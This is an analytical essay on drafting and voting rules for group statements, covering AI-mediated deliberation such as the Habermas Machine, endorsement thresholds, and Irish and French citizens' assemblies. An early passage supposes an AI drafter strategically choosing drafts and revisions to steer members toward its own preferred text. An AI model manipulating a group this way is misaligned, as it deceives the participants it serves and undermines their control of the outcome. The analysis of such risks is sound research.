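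How often this happens depends on the group. Members who have deliberated together may agree on which options are extreme and which are moderate, which makes cycles less likely. An up-or-down vote avoids cycles and always leads to a decision, an advantage that Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge.

Amendments also favour confident speakers. Someone has to write the alternative wording, propose it in front of the group and defend it against objections. A member who is shy, tired or working in a second language may let a bad clause stand, and a practised speaker may win support for a worse one. In the experiment by Frechette and colleagues, a die roll decided who could amend a proposal, so confidence gave nobody an advantage. Where confidence does help, amendments may replace the drafter's slant with that of the most vocal members.

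### Critiques and amendments compared

In AI mediation, participants mostly submit critiques, which the drafter may interpret, rather than amendments. Suppose the drafter in the five-member example starts with a text at 8, and four members write that it goes too far. The drafter can soften the tone of a sentence, leave the position at 8 and put the text to an up-or-down vote. The text will still pass if rejection means returning to 2.

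Participants may be able to choose between the first draft and a revision, as in the Habermas Machine's final choice. The first draft is then the reversion point, so the drafter has written both options. A revision at 7.5 would beat the text at 8 by four votes to one. The critiques would appear to have worked, but the text would still be 2.5 points above the median. A calculating drafter could do even better by starting at 10 and revising to 9, its ideal text, which all five members would prefer to the first draft. Nothing suggests that the Habermas Machine does this.

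Critiques are also harder to count than amendments. A member who calls a text "too strong" may want a weaker recommendation, a gentler tone or a mention of people's doubts, and the drafter can respond with any of these. When critiques conflict, the drafter decides which to follow. An amendment that changes "may" to "should" has one meaning, and a vote on it shows how many members want the change.

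There is still a good case for critiques. A hundred people can write them at the same time in a few minutes. They are private, so nobody has to contradict a neighbour or speak in front of an expert. They are also open to people who write poorly. A member can write "not fair on people who work nights" and leave the mediator to find the wording, while an amendment would require a finished clause.

A critique also does not need majority support to influence the statement, as the minority's growing weight in the Habermas Machine's statements suggested. In the earlier example, free amendment leads to the median of 5, no matter how far away the member at 8 is. A faithful drafter who averaged the five positions after reading everyone's critiques would arrive at 5.2, which is almost the same result but makes some allowance for the member at 8 and avoids a long debate.

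The choice between critiques and amendments depends largely on how far participants can trust the drafter. A faithful drafter can do more with critiques than most groups could do with amendments in the same time. But if the drafter is biased, critiques leave it in control of the wording, while an amendment right lets a majority overrule it.

A convener could combine the two methods. The mediator would turn each critique into an exact change of wording, and the participant who wrote the critique would confirm that the change matches what they meant. Participants would then vote between the draft wording and any change that had enough support. This would help people who find drafting difficult without leaving the decision to the mediator. But the choice blindness experiments suggest that many participants would confirm a change that meant something different from what they had asked for.

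## What an endorsement threshold filters out and what it lets through

The endorsement threshold is the share of participants who must approve a text before the group adopts it. In the five-member example, the members' ideal points are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the group returns to 2 if it rejects the text, and the drafter wants a text at 9. Raising the threshold lowers the highest position the drafter can get approved.

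| Votes needed | Strongest text that passes | Compared with the median of 5 | Members whose ideal is within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 8 | 3 above | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 1 above | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 below | 3 |

A four-vote rule removes two-thirds of the drafter's gain over the median. Unanimity puts the text below the median, because the member at 3 prefers the current policy to anything above 4. That member would block a text at 5, even though three of the five would prefer it. If the most reluctant member's ideal were 2, no change could pass. Unanimity therefore moves power from the drafter to whoever least wants change, who may or may not have better reasons than the others.

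A small change in the threshold can have a large effect or none. If 100 members held these five ideals in equal numbers, thresholds of 75 and 80 per cent would both allow a text at 6, but a threshold of 81 per cent would bring it down to 4.

A higher threshold also gives more weight to the few members who notice a distortion. Suppose each of five members independently has a one-in-five chance of noticing it, and votes no if they notice it and yes otherwise. The draft then fails about 6 per cent of the time if it needs three yes votes, 26 per cent if it needs four and 67 per cent if it needs all five. Real groups would probably reject the draft less often, since a member who notices the distortion may still vote yes when the alternative is bad. In an assembly of 100 with an 80 per cent rule, 21 members would have to notice the distortion and vote no to block the text.

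### Inclusion and omission

These calculations assume a drafter who wants more change than the members do. A drafter who wants less change has an easier task. All five members would accept a text at 2.5, since each prefers it to 2, so it would pass even under unanimity, although four of them want a text at 4 or above.

A drafter who wants no change could also write a text that is too strong to pass. To fail, the text would have to go above 8 under majority rule, but only above 6 under a four-vote rule and above 4 under unanimity. Under unanimity, the drafter could therefore propose exactly what the median member wants and still keep the current policy, and the group would appear to have failed to agree on a reasonable text.

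Voters can reject wording they see in a draft, but a vote to approve or reject the draft can't add a point it omits. Amendment rights help only if the threshold for amendments is low enough. Suppose 70 of 100 members want a clause about polling stations in schools, and any change to the draft needs 80 votes. Supporters can't add the clause if the drafter leaves it out, and opponents can't remove it if the drafter includes it. The drafter therefore decides whether the clause appears, whereas under simple majority rule the 70 supporters would get it in either case.

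*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes protecting minorities without a fixed threshold. It criticises the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, for letting even a slight majority override everyone else. For example, if a language model wrote 99 neutral statements that voters saw as interchangeable and one that insulted a minority, a slight majority could make the insult win by preferring it. The paper recommends choosing from the "proportional veto core" instead. A coalition that makes up a share t of the group can then block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives, and that set accounts for more than 1 − t of what the model would write. A coalition of 30 per cent, for instance, can block a statement if its members agree that more than 70 per cent of the model's output would be better.

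This protects minorities from statements they strongly dislike, but it depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose only 5 per cent of its drafts treat the voting age as a question of who will live with today's decisions, and some members prefer only those drafts to a statement about maturity. These members can block that statement only if they make up more than 95 per cent of the group. If the model never writes such a draft, even the whole group can't block the statement on these grounds. The researchers accept that the mix of possible statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their simulations, language models poorly tuned to the population wrote statements that did markedly worse by this standard.

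### The pull towards vague wording

A drafter who needs more votes might make the text vaguer. More people could presumably support "young people should have more say" than "the voting age should be 16", because each could imagine a different policy. The group could then meet a high threshold by postponing its disagreement until someone had to apply the text.

The best available evidence does not support the idea that vague statements are more popular. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, count a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in particular cases. If a share p of judgements is that a policy permits a case, the disagreement score is

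4p(1 − p),

which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 when nine in ten judgements agree. The policy's ambiguity is its average score over many cases. To measure this at scale, the researchers had language models invent the cases and play the people judging them. On 20 policies about speech at universities, the resulting ranking correlated moderately (0.48) with one based on human judgements.

They then looked at four consultations on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, many of them written by other participants. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. Polis had sorted the participants in each consultation into two main opinion groups, and the researchers measured a statement's common ground by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates. Ambiguous statements did not reliably score higher on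 this measure in any of the four.

Dong and colleagues also analysed about 70 Habermas Machine statements on each of eight topics, from groups whose members had started on opposite sides. The more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" answers and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents, and a yes-or-no vote would hide much of that lost enthusiasm.

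These results are correlations between different statements, and most of the people who wrote on Polis were presumably not trying to meet an 80 per cent threshold. A better test would put a precise proposal to one group and a vaguer version to another. Broad remits could also produce vague recommendations regardless of the threshold. Meyer-Ohlendorf (2022), in *The Conference on the Future of Europe*, makes a clearly defined scope one of his conditions for making citizens' panels a regular part of EU decision-making.

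Even if vagueness wins few votes, people who are rewarded for support may still try it. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals. A language model predicted how much each of 90 people, interviewed earlier by an AI system, would support each draft. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the predicted support. Both groups ended with predicted support of around 70 to 75 per cent. One student who couldn't hear the reasons described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

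That group's drafts were less likely to acknowledge opposing views, averaging 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the other group, but they were not reliably less specific. Because a model predicted the support, the study can't show whether real voters would have rewarded the masking.

Designers can ask an AI drafter for precision directly. *Generative Social Choice (2025)* prompts the model to take a single clear stance and include a very high level of detail. Precision is easier to achieve with this method than in a single group statement, because it produces several statements for different groups and does not need one text that everyone can accept.

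### Thresholds in use and what a yes means

DemocracyNext's figure of 75 to 80 per cent applies to each recommendation separately. In Australia, newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* recommends an 80 per cent supermajority for a jury's final decision. newDemocracy is a research foundation that runs juries of about 30 to 40 people, and it wants to move members away from contests between two sides. In a jury of 35, a bare majority could ignore 17 people, but under the 80 per cent rule any eight can block a decision. The foundation reports that its juries rarely need to vote and are often unanimous.

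In a submission to the parliament of Victoria, newDemocracy also draws an analogy with court juries, where 11 of 12 jurors generally have to agree. The analogy supports the idea that the public will trust a small group that has heard all the evidence and largely agrees. It applies less well to the wording of a statement, because jurors answer a question set by others, usually with "guilty" or "not guilty", and can't reach agreement by making the verdict vaguer.

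Some assemblies set a lower threshold. Bürgerrat's *EU citizens' panel recommends European citizens' panels* reports that a 200-person panel on democracy, rights and security set its threshold at 70 per cent, and only three of its 42 recommendations fell short. Members may also have softened or dropped proposals that they expected to fail, so this count may understate the threshold's effect. The parliamentary resolution that set up Ireland's Citizens' Assembly in 2016 required only a majority of the members present and voting.

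A simple majority has the advantage of not favouring existing policy. Under an 80 per cent rule, a proposal with 79 per cent support fails, and the minority gets the outcome it wanted. That may be acceptable if the assembly's job is to find proposals with broad support, but less so if the authority must choose between two options. A convener could also report failed proposals with their vote counts, so that readers do not mistake a narrow failure for a lack of interest.

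The meaning of a percentage also depends on whether participants are saying "I agree" or "I can live with it". In the five-member example, four members can live with the text at 6, meaning they find it no worse than the current policy. If agreement means a text is within one point of a member's ideal, only two of them agree with it, and no text on the line would get four votes. A group that required 80 per cent agreement in this stricter sense might therefore produce nothing. If it required only acceptance, it would produce a text, but outside readers could mistake that text for the group's shared view.

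newDemocracy treats "group consent" as a form of consensus, and DemocracyNext's advice to vote on the intent of a recommendation similarly allows members to accept imperfect wording. Both are practical. But a convener could ask members to choose between "I agree", "I can live with it" and "I object", and publish all three counts. If 25 per cent agreed and 55 per cent could live with the text, it would still reach 80 per cent, and readers would know that most of this support was tolerance.

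### A share of the group or of each camp

An overall threshold protects a minority only if the minority is large enough. In a group with 80 members from one camp and 20 from another, a text can reach 80 per cent support even if everyone in the smaller camp rejects it. A rule that required 80 per cent support within each camp would stop that text, but it would also let five members of the smaller camp block a text that the other 95 people support, so it has some of the same effects as requiring unanimity.

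Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used a measure of this kind with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. They expected unequal numbers from each side, so they judged each statement by its agreement rate in the group that agreed with it least. About 120 people took part in the joint phase in 2024. A language model drafted statements from participants' own words, and representatives of all sides reviewed them before the final vote. Every published statement had at least 84 per cent agreement in each group, and five demands to world leaders had at least 90 per cent.

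That is impressive agreement in the circumstances, though the participants already worked for peace. The process had also selected for agreement before the vote, because the model worked only from responses that seemed likely to bridge the groups. In earlier separate dialogues, each of the three groups had produced a statement supporting two states, an independent Palestinian state, or recognition of one. None of the five joint demands mentions a Palestinian state, although one proposes a fund to prepare for "a comprehensive long-term solution". Konya and colleagues deliberately published only some of the results, so readers can't tell whether the idea failed to win enough support or didn't come up as a demand. The 90 per cent figure doesn't help, because it covers only the statements that reached the vote.

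Someone also has to decide how to divide participants into camps. The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group, because a division into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised them. This gave them as much influence as each of the other groups. Dividing people further by age, gender and religion would have protected more minorities, but it would also have made it more likely that a low predicted score in one small subgroup would rule out a useful statement. The researchers therefore added a second selection method, which finds the main line of disagreement from the votes.

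Letting software divide participants into groups does not make the division neutral. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the platform is designed to report only two to five opinion groups. The groups it exports also can't be reproduced from the votes alone, partly because each calculation starts from the previous one. If a convener required 80 per cent agreement within each Polis group, a text could pass or fail because of how the software drew the groups.

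### Abstentions and missing votes

Every threshold also needs a rule about people who do not vote yes or no. Suppose 60 of 100 members vote for a text, 15 vote against it and 25 abstain. The text has 80 per cent support among those who voted, but 60 per cent among all members. If the rule counts the whole group, an abstention has the same effect as a no. If it counts only votes cast, unsure members who abstain make it easier for the text to pass. DemocracyNext suggests that assemblies can vote by raising hands, but if the organisers count only the hands raised in favour, it is easy to confuse abstentions with votes against. In Konya and colleagues' final vote, only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as support, so a neutral answer counted against the statement.

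The problem is greater online, where many participants never see a given statement. Gelauff found that Polis participants had access to less than half of the statements in their conversations, and that they answered more of them when the number remaining looked manageable. A statement with 80 per cent agreement may therefore have been judged by a much smaller group, which may differ from the other participants. In the early rounds of the peacebuilders' dialogue, a statistical method predicted the missing votes from the votes people had cast, so a statement could drop out partly because of predicted votes. In the final vote, the organisers used no predictions and asked all participants to vote on every statement.

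## How citizens' assemblies draft and vote on their recommendations

In a citizens' assembly, an endorsement threshold applies to the final wording of a recommendation, which several people have usually worked on before anyone votes. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, whose 99 members met between May 2022 and January 2023, was typical. Its chair, Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, describes the Irish procedure in *Reflections from the Chair*. Note-takers from an outside agency sat at the members' tables. The chair and the secretariat, a team of seconded civil servants, reviewed summaries of each session and drafted recommendations from them. Members then discussed, refined and voted on the drafts.

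A remark at a table becomes a note, then a line in a summary, and then perhaps part of a draft before the person who made it sees it again. Whoever writes the summary decides which remarks count as duplicates. If one table wants free buses for students and another wants more buses in rural areas, the writer might merge these into "better public transport" and lose both proposals.

### Members as drafters

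DemocracyNext's guide describes a procedure with fewer steps between what members say and the written text. It advises members to draft in small groups, return to the text several times, then review all the recommendations together and look for remaining disagreements. Members should always have the final say over the wording.

Even so, most members end up approving text they didn't write. If 100 members sit at ten tables and each table writes five recommendations, each member helps to write five of the 50 and has to judge the other 45 as a reader. But the drafters are fellow members, who have one vote each and are in the room to explain what they meant.

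Having members draft their own recommendations works best when the subject allows plain wording. A small group can write a usable recommendation for safer cycling in an afternoon, but if it drafts a constitutional change, courts may interpret the wording quite differently from what the group intended.

### Ireland's ballots on the Eighth Amendment

Ireland's assembly on abortion faced that difficulty. Article 40.3.3, added to the constitution by the Eighth Amendment, gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. After four weekends of evidence and discussion, members met on 22 and 23 April 2017 to vote on recommendations to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Readers can follow the wording from draft to vote in the transcript published by the Citizens' Assembly (2017).

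Members had suggested issues for the ballot at their March meeting. The secretariat collated the suggestions, and the chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, led the drafting. She met a steering group of members twice and a group of expert advisers weekly. She estimated that the ballot had taken perhaps 15 hours. Members received the draft before Easter, about a week ahead of the vote.

Members could propose changes to the chair's draft ballot, but the chair decided which ones they could vote on. According to the Citizens' Assembly's procedural note, *Final Weekend on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* (2017), the chair, Laffoy, would consider each suggestion and put the suitable ones to a vote. A majority could adopt a change by voice or show of hands. If a change failed, the chair's wording stood. Members then voted in secret on the agreed ballot.

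Members voted on the first two ballots as drafted. They voted 79 to 12 against keeping the article in full, and 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply repeal it.

Ballot 3 offered two kinds of replacement. The constitution could give parliament an explicit power to legislate, or it could deal with the subject itself and so limit what parliament could do. In the draft, both options covered "termination of pregnancy and any rights of the unborn". One table asked the chair to add the rights of the mother. Laffoy suggested "woman" instead, to match a 2013 law. A member at another table then asked whether this wording would let parliament legislate on any aspect of a woman's life. The legal advisers agreed this was a problem, and the phrase became "any rights of the pregnant woman".

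Another member wanted to delete "any rights of the unborn" from the option that gave parliament the power, fearing that the words would bring back the article the assembly had just voted to remove. The advisers replied that the deletion could backfire, because a court might find such rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to restrict parliament. The member repeated the proposal. Laffoy at first listed it among three versions that members could choose between, but after more discussion, including criticism from other members, she declined to put it to a vote. Her legal reasoning may well have been right, but members had heard it and could have rejected the change themselves.

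The secretariat then printed the new ballot without the word "constitutional" in one option. It discarded the votes already cast and started again. Members chose to give parliament the power by 51 votes to 38, with three stating no opinion.

The order of the ballots makes this result harder to interpret. Members who wanted repeal often wanted to return power to parliament, so many of them probably chose the option closest to that in Ballot 3. If all 39 members who wanted repeal did so, only 12 of the 51 votes came from anyone else, and the winning option may have been the first choice of very few members. The ballots were secret, so nobody can check. Alternatively, many members may have voted to replace the article because they wanted parliament's power to be legally secure.

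One member said that 13 people were also concerned about Ballot 2 because of how heavily the chair, Laffoy, had emphasized the legal uncertainty of repeal just before the vote. Six members changing sides would have reversed the result. Laffoy read out her notes, saw nothing misleading in them and refused a second vote. Another member said angrily that intelligent people had known what they were voting for. One member also complained that the options in Ballot 3 "funnel us into voting on abortion", although the article had effects beyond abortion.

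### From eight reasons to thirteen

On Sunday, members turned to Ballot 4B, which asked when termination of pregnancy should be lawful. The draft listed eight reasons, and for each one members could choose "never", one of two time limits, no time limit, or no opinion. After table discussions and questions from the floor, the list had grown to 13. The table's last column combines everyone who would allow termination for each reason at some stage of pregnancy, as published on the Citizens' Assembly (2017) results page.

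| Reason | Change from the draft | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | None | 99% |
| Real and substantial risk to her life by suicide | None | 95% |
| Serious risk to her physical health | None | 93% |
| Serious risk to her mental health | None | 90% |
| Serious risk to her health | Added | 91% |
| Risk to her physical health | Added | 79% |
| Risk to her mental health | Added | 78% |
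| Risk to her health | Added | 78% |
| Pregnancy as a result of rape | None | 89% |
| Foetal abnormality likely to cause death before or shortly after birth | None | 89% |
| Significant foetal abnormality not likely to cause such a death | None | 80% |
| Socio-economic reasons | Added | 72% |
| No restriction as to reasons | Reworded from "available on request" | 64% |

Members got most of these changes by adding rows. When some of them wanted to stop distinguishing physical from mental health, the legal adviser Oran Doyle opposed deleting the separate rows, because a majority would then prevent others from expressing a view. He proposed adding a combined row instead. This is a sensible rule for a ballot, since members can fill in an unnecessary row quickly but can't vote for an option that is missing. However, the extra rows made the ballot more complex. The final page had 65 boxes, and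 several members asked how to fill them in without contradicting themselves.

Support was 12 to 14 percentage points lower without the word "serious". This suggests that people can be sensitive to a single adjective when they see both versions side by side, whereas participants in the choice blindness experiments had only their memory for comparison. But part of the gap could come from members who chose "no opinion" on rows they considered redundant, if the percentages exclude those members, as they did for the earlier ballots.

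Without the additions to the original draft, parliament would have learned that about nine in ten members accepted serious risks to health as a reason, but not that almost eight in ten would accept any risk to health.

Support also varied too much between rows for everyone to have simply approved the whole list. If the percentages share roughly the same base, at least 35 per cent of members must have accepted a physical risk to life as a reason but rejected termination without restriction. Others may have approved every row, but not necessarily through inattention, since someone who wants no restriction as to reasons would logically accept the other 12 reasons too. The 99 per cent for a risk to the woman's life is easy to believe, because the law already allowed termination on that ground.

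If all 13 rows had received about 95 per cent, it would have been much harder to tell whether members agreed on everything or just ticked the same column down the page. The biodiversity assembly's results also varied. ConstitutionNet's *Ireland’s Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* reports that 83 per cent backed a referendum on environmental rights, while about 60 per cent wanted the state to encourage a more plant-based diet. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly on biodiversity loss calls for switch to more plant-based diet* (2023) reports that the diet recommendation was originally about "eating less meat". Members never voted on the two wordings side by side, so it is unclear whether the gentler one increased support.

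### Ranking prepared options

An assembly can also ask members to rank complete policy options, often prepared by experts. This saves time and makes it more likely that each option is workable. But members can't combine parts of different options, and the ranking doesn't measure support for options that nobody prepared.

Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use voted by ranking options in October 2023. They had five options for cannabis, including the existing criminal approach, a "comprehensive health-led" response, and legalisation with regulation. Legalisation led the health-led response by 36 first preferences to 23, with ten for the existing approach, as The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly votes to end current approach to possession of drugs* (2023) reports. After the other options were eliminated and their votes transferred, the health-led response won by 39 to 38.

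Ranking showed that most members whose favourite had dropped out preferred the health-led response over legalisation, which a single choice would have hidden. That is a good argument for ranking, but the method only works if members know how to use it. The Journal reports that one member told the chair that the voting had not been properly explained, and that a number of people had marked only one of the five options. The margin in the final round was one vote, and ten ballots did not count in that round if all 87 members who voted that day took part in the cannabis vote.

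The next day, members asked for the recommendations to mention the confusion, according to Hot Press (2023), which relied partly on an advocacy group's posts. A drafter who reported only that a majority supported the health-led response would be accurate, but readers would not learn how close the vote was or why some members distrusted it.

### What members vote on, and how

Assemblies can vote on a single line, a measure, a theme or a whole report. In Ballot 4B, members voted on single lines, while DemocracyNext recommends a vote on each recommendation. France's climate convention grouped many of its measures for the vote. Voting on larger units allows the bundling described earlier. Voting on smaller units shows which parts have support, but the results can be incoherent. For example, one majority might support cheaper buses while another rejects every way of paying for them.

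A single ballot item can also combine separate points. The Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Ballot Paper 9*, from the assembly on drugs use, stated that medicinal cannabis was outside the assembly's remit and proposed sending submissions on the subject to a parliamentary committee. Both points shared one set of boxes for "agree", "disagree" and "don't know", so a member who wanted to send the submissions but thought the subject was within the remit could not express that view on the ballot.

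Members may not vote on all of the final text. In 2017, members wrote further suggestions on a form, and the secretariat looked for points of consensus among them. Laffoy included five in the final report, on subjects such as sex education and access to obstetric care. At least one closely followed a member's request from the floor. Decriminalising abortion also came up in the responses but was not among the five, and the results page gives no count for any suggestion. Under the procedural note, members were to receive the finished report "for information", so they did not vote on its account of their reasons either. The Citizens' Assembly on drugs use similarly listed its recommendations and left the full explanation of each to the final report.

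Small changes can slip in at this stage. Members had objected to the phrase "any rights of the woman" and got "pregnant" added, yet the 2017 results page describes Ballot 3 without that word. This is probably a harmless slip, but a reader who relied on the summary would get the uncorrected wording.

The 2017 assembly settled the wording by open vote and the substance by secret ballot. A retired returning officer, who had run public elections, supervised the voting booths and the locked ballot boxes. Secrecy mattered because two members had complained about lobbying in the room. The open votes were quicker but less exact. The secretary stopped counting at 40 hands for the revised Ballot 3, with 92 members eligible to vote, and Laffoy judged the vote on the additions to Ballot 4B by eye, though she offered a full count. Members also had to raise their hands on a live stream, which could discourage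 someone from supporting an unpopular addition.

The biodiversity assembly took its last vote online in the week after its final meeting, as RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss agrees wording of almost 100 recommendations* reports. Voting at home gives members privacy and time to reread the recommendations. But the meetings are over by then, so a member who spots a mistake can only vote against the whole recommendation or let the mistake stand.

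The choice of answers also matters, because a yes-or-no question is easy to count but a scale can separate enthusiasm from tolerance. The Irish "prefer not to state an opinion" box was meant only to spare members who had opposed any change from having to choose between kinds of change. On Sunday, the advisers accepted that members could also use it to reject the distinction between physical and mental health. A mark in the box could therefore mean indifference, opposition to any change or an objection to the question. The assembly added a separate question on whether the law should draw that distinction, so that members could register this objection directly.

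Even that question changed after members had approved it. They voted by show of hands to add the statement that "there is no distinction" between physical and mental health, but the printed ballot said that "a distinction should not be drawn". The first wording is a claim about health and the second is about policy, so a person could easily accept only one of them. The secretary read out the new wording before the secret vote, which gave members a chance to notice the change.

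### Time and members' own assessments

Members often have little time in the final stage for the amount of text. For Ballot 4B, they had about 45 minutes at their tables, and agreeing the wording took roughly three and a quarter hours from the start of the morning, which is generous for one page. The biodiversity assembly agreed almost 100 recommendations at its last meeting. If a weekend allows 12 hours of work, that is about seven minutes each, and some must have had far less, since Ní Shúilleabháin described the debate on diet as one of the more robust. The members had already asked parliament for extra time to discuss recommendations for particular sectors, as the Citizens' Assembly reported after an earlier meeting. They agreed 159 recommendations in total.

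Members do not always welcome more time for wording. Late on the Saturday in 2017, one member complained that the group was getting bogged down in commas and "ands", and another said the ballots had become too confusing to follow. Tired members may approve a text just to finish, which is a reason to schedule drafting before the last afternoon.

Surveys tend to find that members are satisfied. The Scottish Government's research report *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* found that large majorities were satisfied with every aspect of the process and agreed with the final recommendations. This is some reassurance that members did not feel they had lost control of the text. However, members can be satisfied because they liked the company, the speakers or the result, and overall satisfaction does not show whether anyone compared the final wording with earlier drafts.

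The standard questionnaire would not settle this. DemocracyNext's *Assembly Member Questionnaire*, taken from OECD guidelines, asks how far members felt pressured to agree and how far their contributions made it into the recommendations. Members who wanted more time can say they would have spent it on the final wording. But no question asks whether a recommendation's meaning changed between drafts, or whether members noticed. The first question about time is also faulty. Its answers include "No, I think the amount of time was just right", but none says the process was too short, although later questions ask how much extra time would have helped.

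Ní Shúilleabháin acknowledges that the chair has a lot of power, and that appointing one risks leaving members feeling that the process isn't theirs. She tried to counter this by changing the programme in response to members, for instance by adding a session on the rights of nature. Her account is useful on what a conscientious chair does, but it can't show how members felt about the drafts.

A record of edits would be better evidence than satisfaction scores or a chair's recollections. The transcript of the 2017 weekend allows such a count. Two of the four ballots went to the vote unchanged. Members obtained one substantive addition to Ballot 3. In Ballot 4B, they obtained five new reasons, one rewording and an extra question. They removed none of the options that the chair and her advisers had drafted.

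## Convener influence on texts that assembly members approved

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate offers unusually good evidence on how far organisers can shape a text that members later approve, because thirty social scientists followed it. In 2020, its members approved a 460-page report that lawyers and technical experts had helped to write, whereas Ireland's assembly on abortion had voted on a few pages of ballots in 2017.

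President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in 2019, after the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests) protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The government asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and submitted 149 measures. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) is the observers' main account.

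### Who wrote the measures

A governance committee set the agenda, invited the speakers and made the voting rules. Fourniau (2022), one of the committee's 15 appointed members, describes it in *Gouverner une Assemblée citoyenne*. The president's office, the environment ministry, a group of activists and the CESE, an advisory council that hosted the convention, had negotiated over who would sit on it. Two of the 150 citizens also attended its meetings, in rotation. The committee appointed 19 technical advisers and six lawyers to help with the measures.

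The lawyers were there because Macron had promised to pass the measures "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government, and in return wanted texts that were ready to become law. According to Gougou and Persico (2020), in *Deciding Together*, an imprecise proposal leaves room for interpretation, so whoever turns it into law can more easily change its content. Legal drafting was therefore partly a protection against steering by ministers after the convention had ended, but it protected members less than they had hoped. According to Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, the government accepted 10 per cent of the recommendations without modification, changed or weakened 37 per cent and rejected the rest.

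The committee divided the subject into five themes (housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work), and members joined one of the five groups at random. According to Courant, one of the observers, tables of about five people drafted measures and quickly presented them to the other 25 in their group. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled the proposals, the technical advisers assessed them and the lawyers put them into legal terms. Members started the next session from the reworked versions. Members might therefore have proposed a measure in November and received the lawyers' version in January, after a strike delayed the fourth session.

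Between the sixth session and the final votes, any member could suggest an amendment to the text, and members voted on each one that had at least 20 supporters. This was a stronger right than Irish members had in 2017, when the chair decided which changes went to a vote. But 20 supporters is a lot to find for a small change of wording, especially when most members reading a measure had not worked on it.

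The lawyers' versions had more protection. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's voting rules (*Reglement des votes CCC*) let members of each thematic group say online whether the legal text matched their measure. The text stayed in the report unless at least 15 of them voted to exclude it. Fifteen was half of a 30-member group, or three-quarters of the participants if only 20 took part. Members who didn't read the legal text or didn't log in had the same effect as members who approved it.

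### Votes on 44 blocks

In June 2020, members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat met for a final three-day session. According to the organiser's page, CESE's *Revoir la dernière session de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), they were to reread, amend and formally adopt all the measures and the text presenting them. They learned the voting rules only a few hours before the votes began. The committee had grouped 150 measures into 44 blocks of one to 13 measures, and each block needed a simple majority to pass.

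Members approved 43 blocks and rejected only a proposal to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28, which many had called unrealistic. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60 per cent, and every other approved block received at least 85 per cent. Members then voted on the report as a whole. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020) reports 95 per cent in favour, but this percentage excludes nine blank ballots among the 150 cast. About 134 of the 154 registered members, or 87 per cent, voted in favour.

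Many members objected to voting by block and wanted to vote on each measure. Giraudet and colleagues agree that this bundling helped to produce the high scores. Democracy International's *Final propositions of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate* lists the blocks in English with their results. The largest block, on urban sprawl, passed with 99 per cent. It included making it easier to requisition empty homes and offices, allowing apartment buildings in suburbs, and keeping schools open in rural areas. Another block, on paying for companies to become greener, included a levy of up to 4 per cent on dividends and passed with 95.1 per cent. In a cross-section of France, probably more than a few members disliked requisitioning or the levy, but the tallies can't show how many.

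However, bundling can't be the whole explanation, because several blocks with only one measure were just as popular. A carbon charge on imports into the EU received 97.7 per cent, and stronger environmental clauses in public contracts 98 per cent. Members do seem to have agreed on a great deal. But the two most disputed proposals, the shorter working week and the speed limit, also had their own blocks. If the committee had put the speed limit in a block with cheaper train tickets and more cycle lanes, it would probably have passed easily, and readers would not have learned that two-fifths of the voters opposed it.

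Trust may explain some of the high scores. Each member had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures. In a survey at the last session, 63 members rated their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10 on average. Relying on people who had spent months on a subject was reasonable, but members who voted on trust may not have checked the text, and the groups they trusted may have relied on their advisers.

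Members also received only rough estimates of each measure's effect on emissions, on a scale from low to high, and these arrived only days before the vote. Nobody had estimated whether the measures together would reach the 40 per cent target, so members who liked the measures still could not judge whether the report answered the question the government had asked.

### What members changed and what never reached them

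Members overruled the organisers on some important matters. The committee had planned a special group on the carbon tax and invited economists to argue for and against it at the second session. A few members angrily interrupted, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never took up the subject again. Members also disliked a group the committee had set up for issues that cut across the five themes, partly because it took active people away from the other groups, and the committee closed it. Members were also given a seventh session after asking for one.

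The referendum is perhaps the best example of members acting on their own reasons rather than the organisers'. The government let members recommend which measures should go to a national vote, and prominent figures on the governance committee encouraged them to use this power. Members refused, by majorities of 60 to 80 per cent, to send their technical measures to a referendum. They requested one only for two changes to the constitution and for a new crime of ecocide (severe damage to the environment). Some feared that voters would not be well enough informed or would use the vote to punish Macron, and others did not want to campaign.

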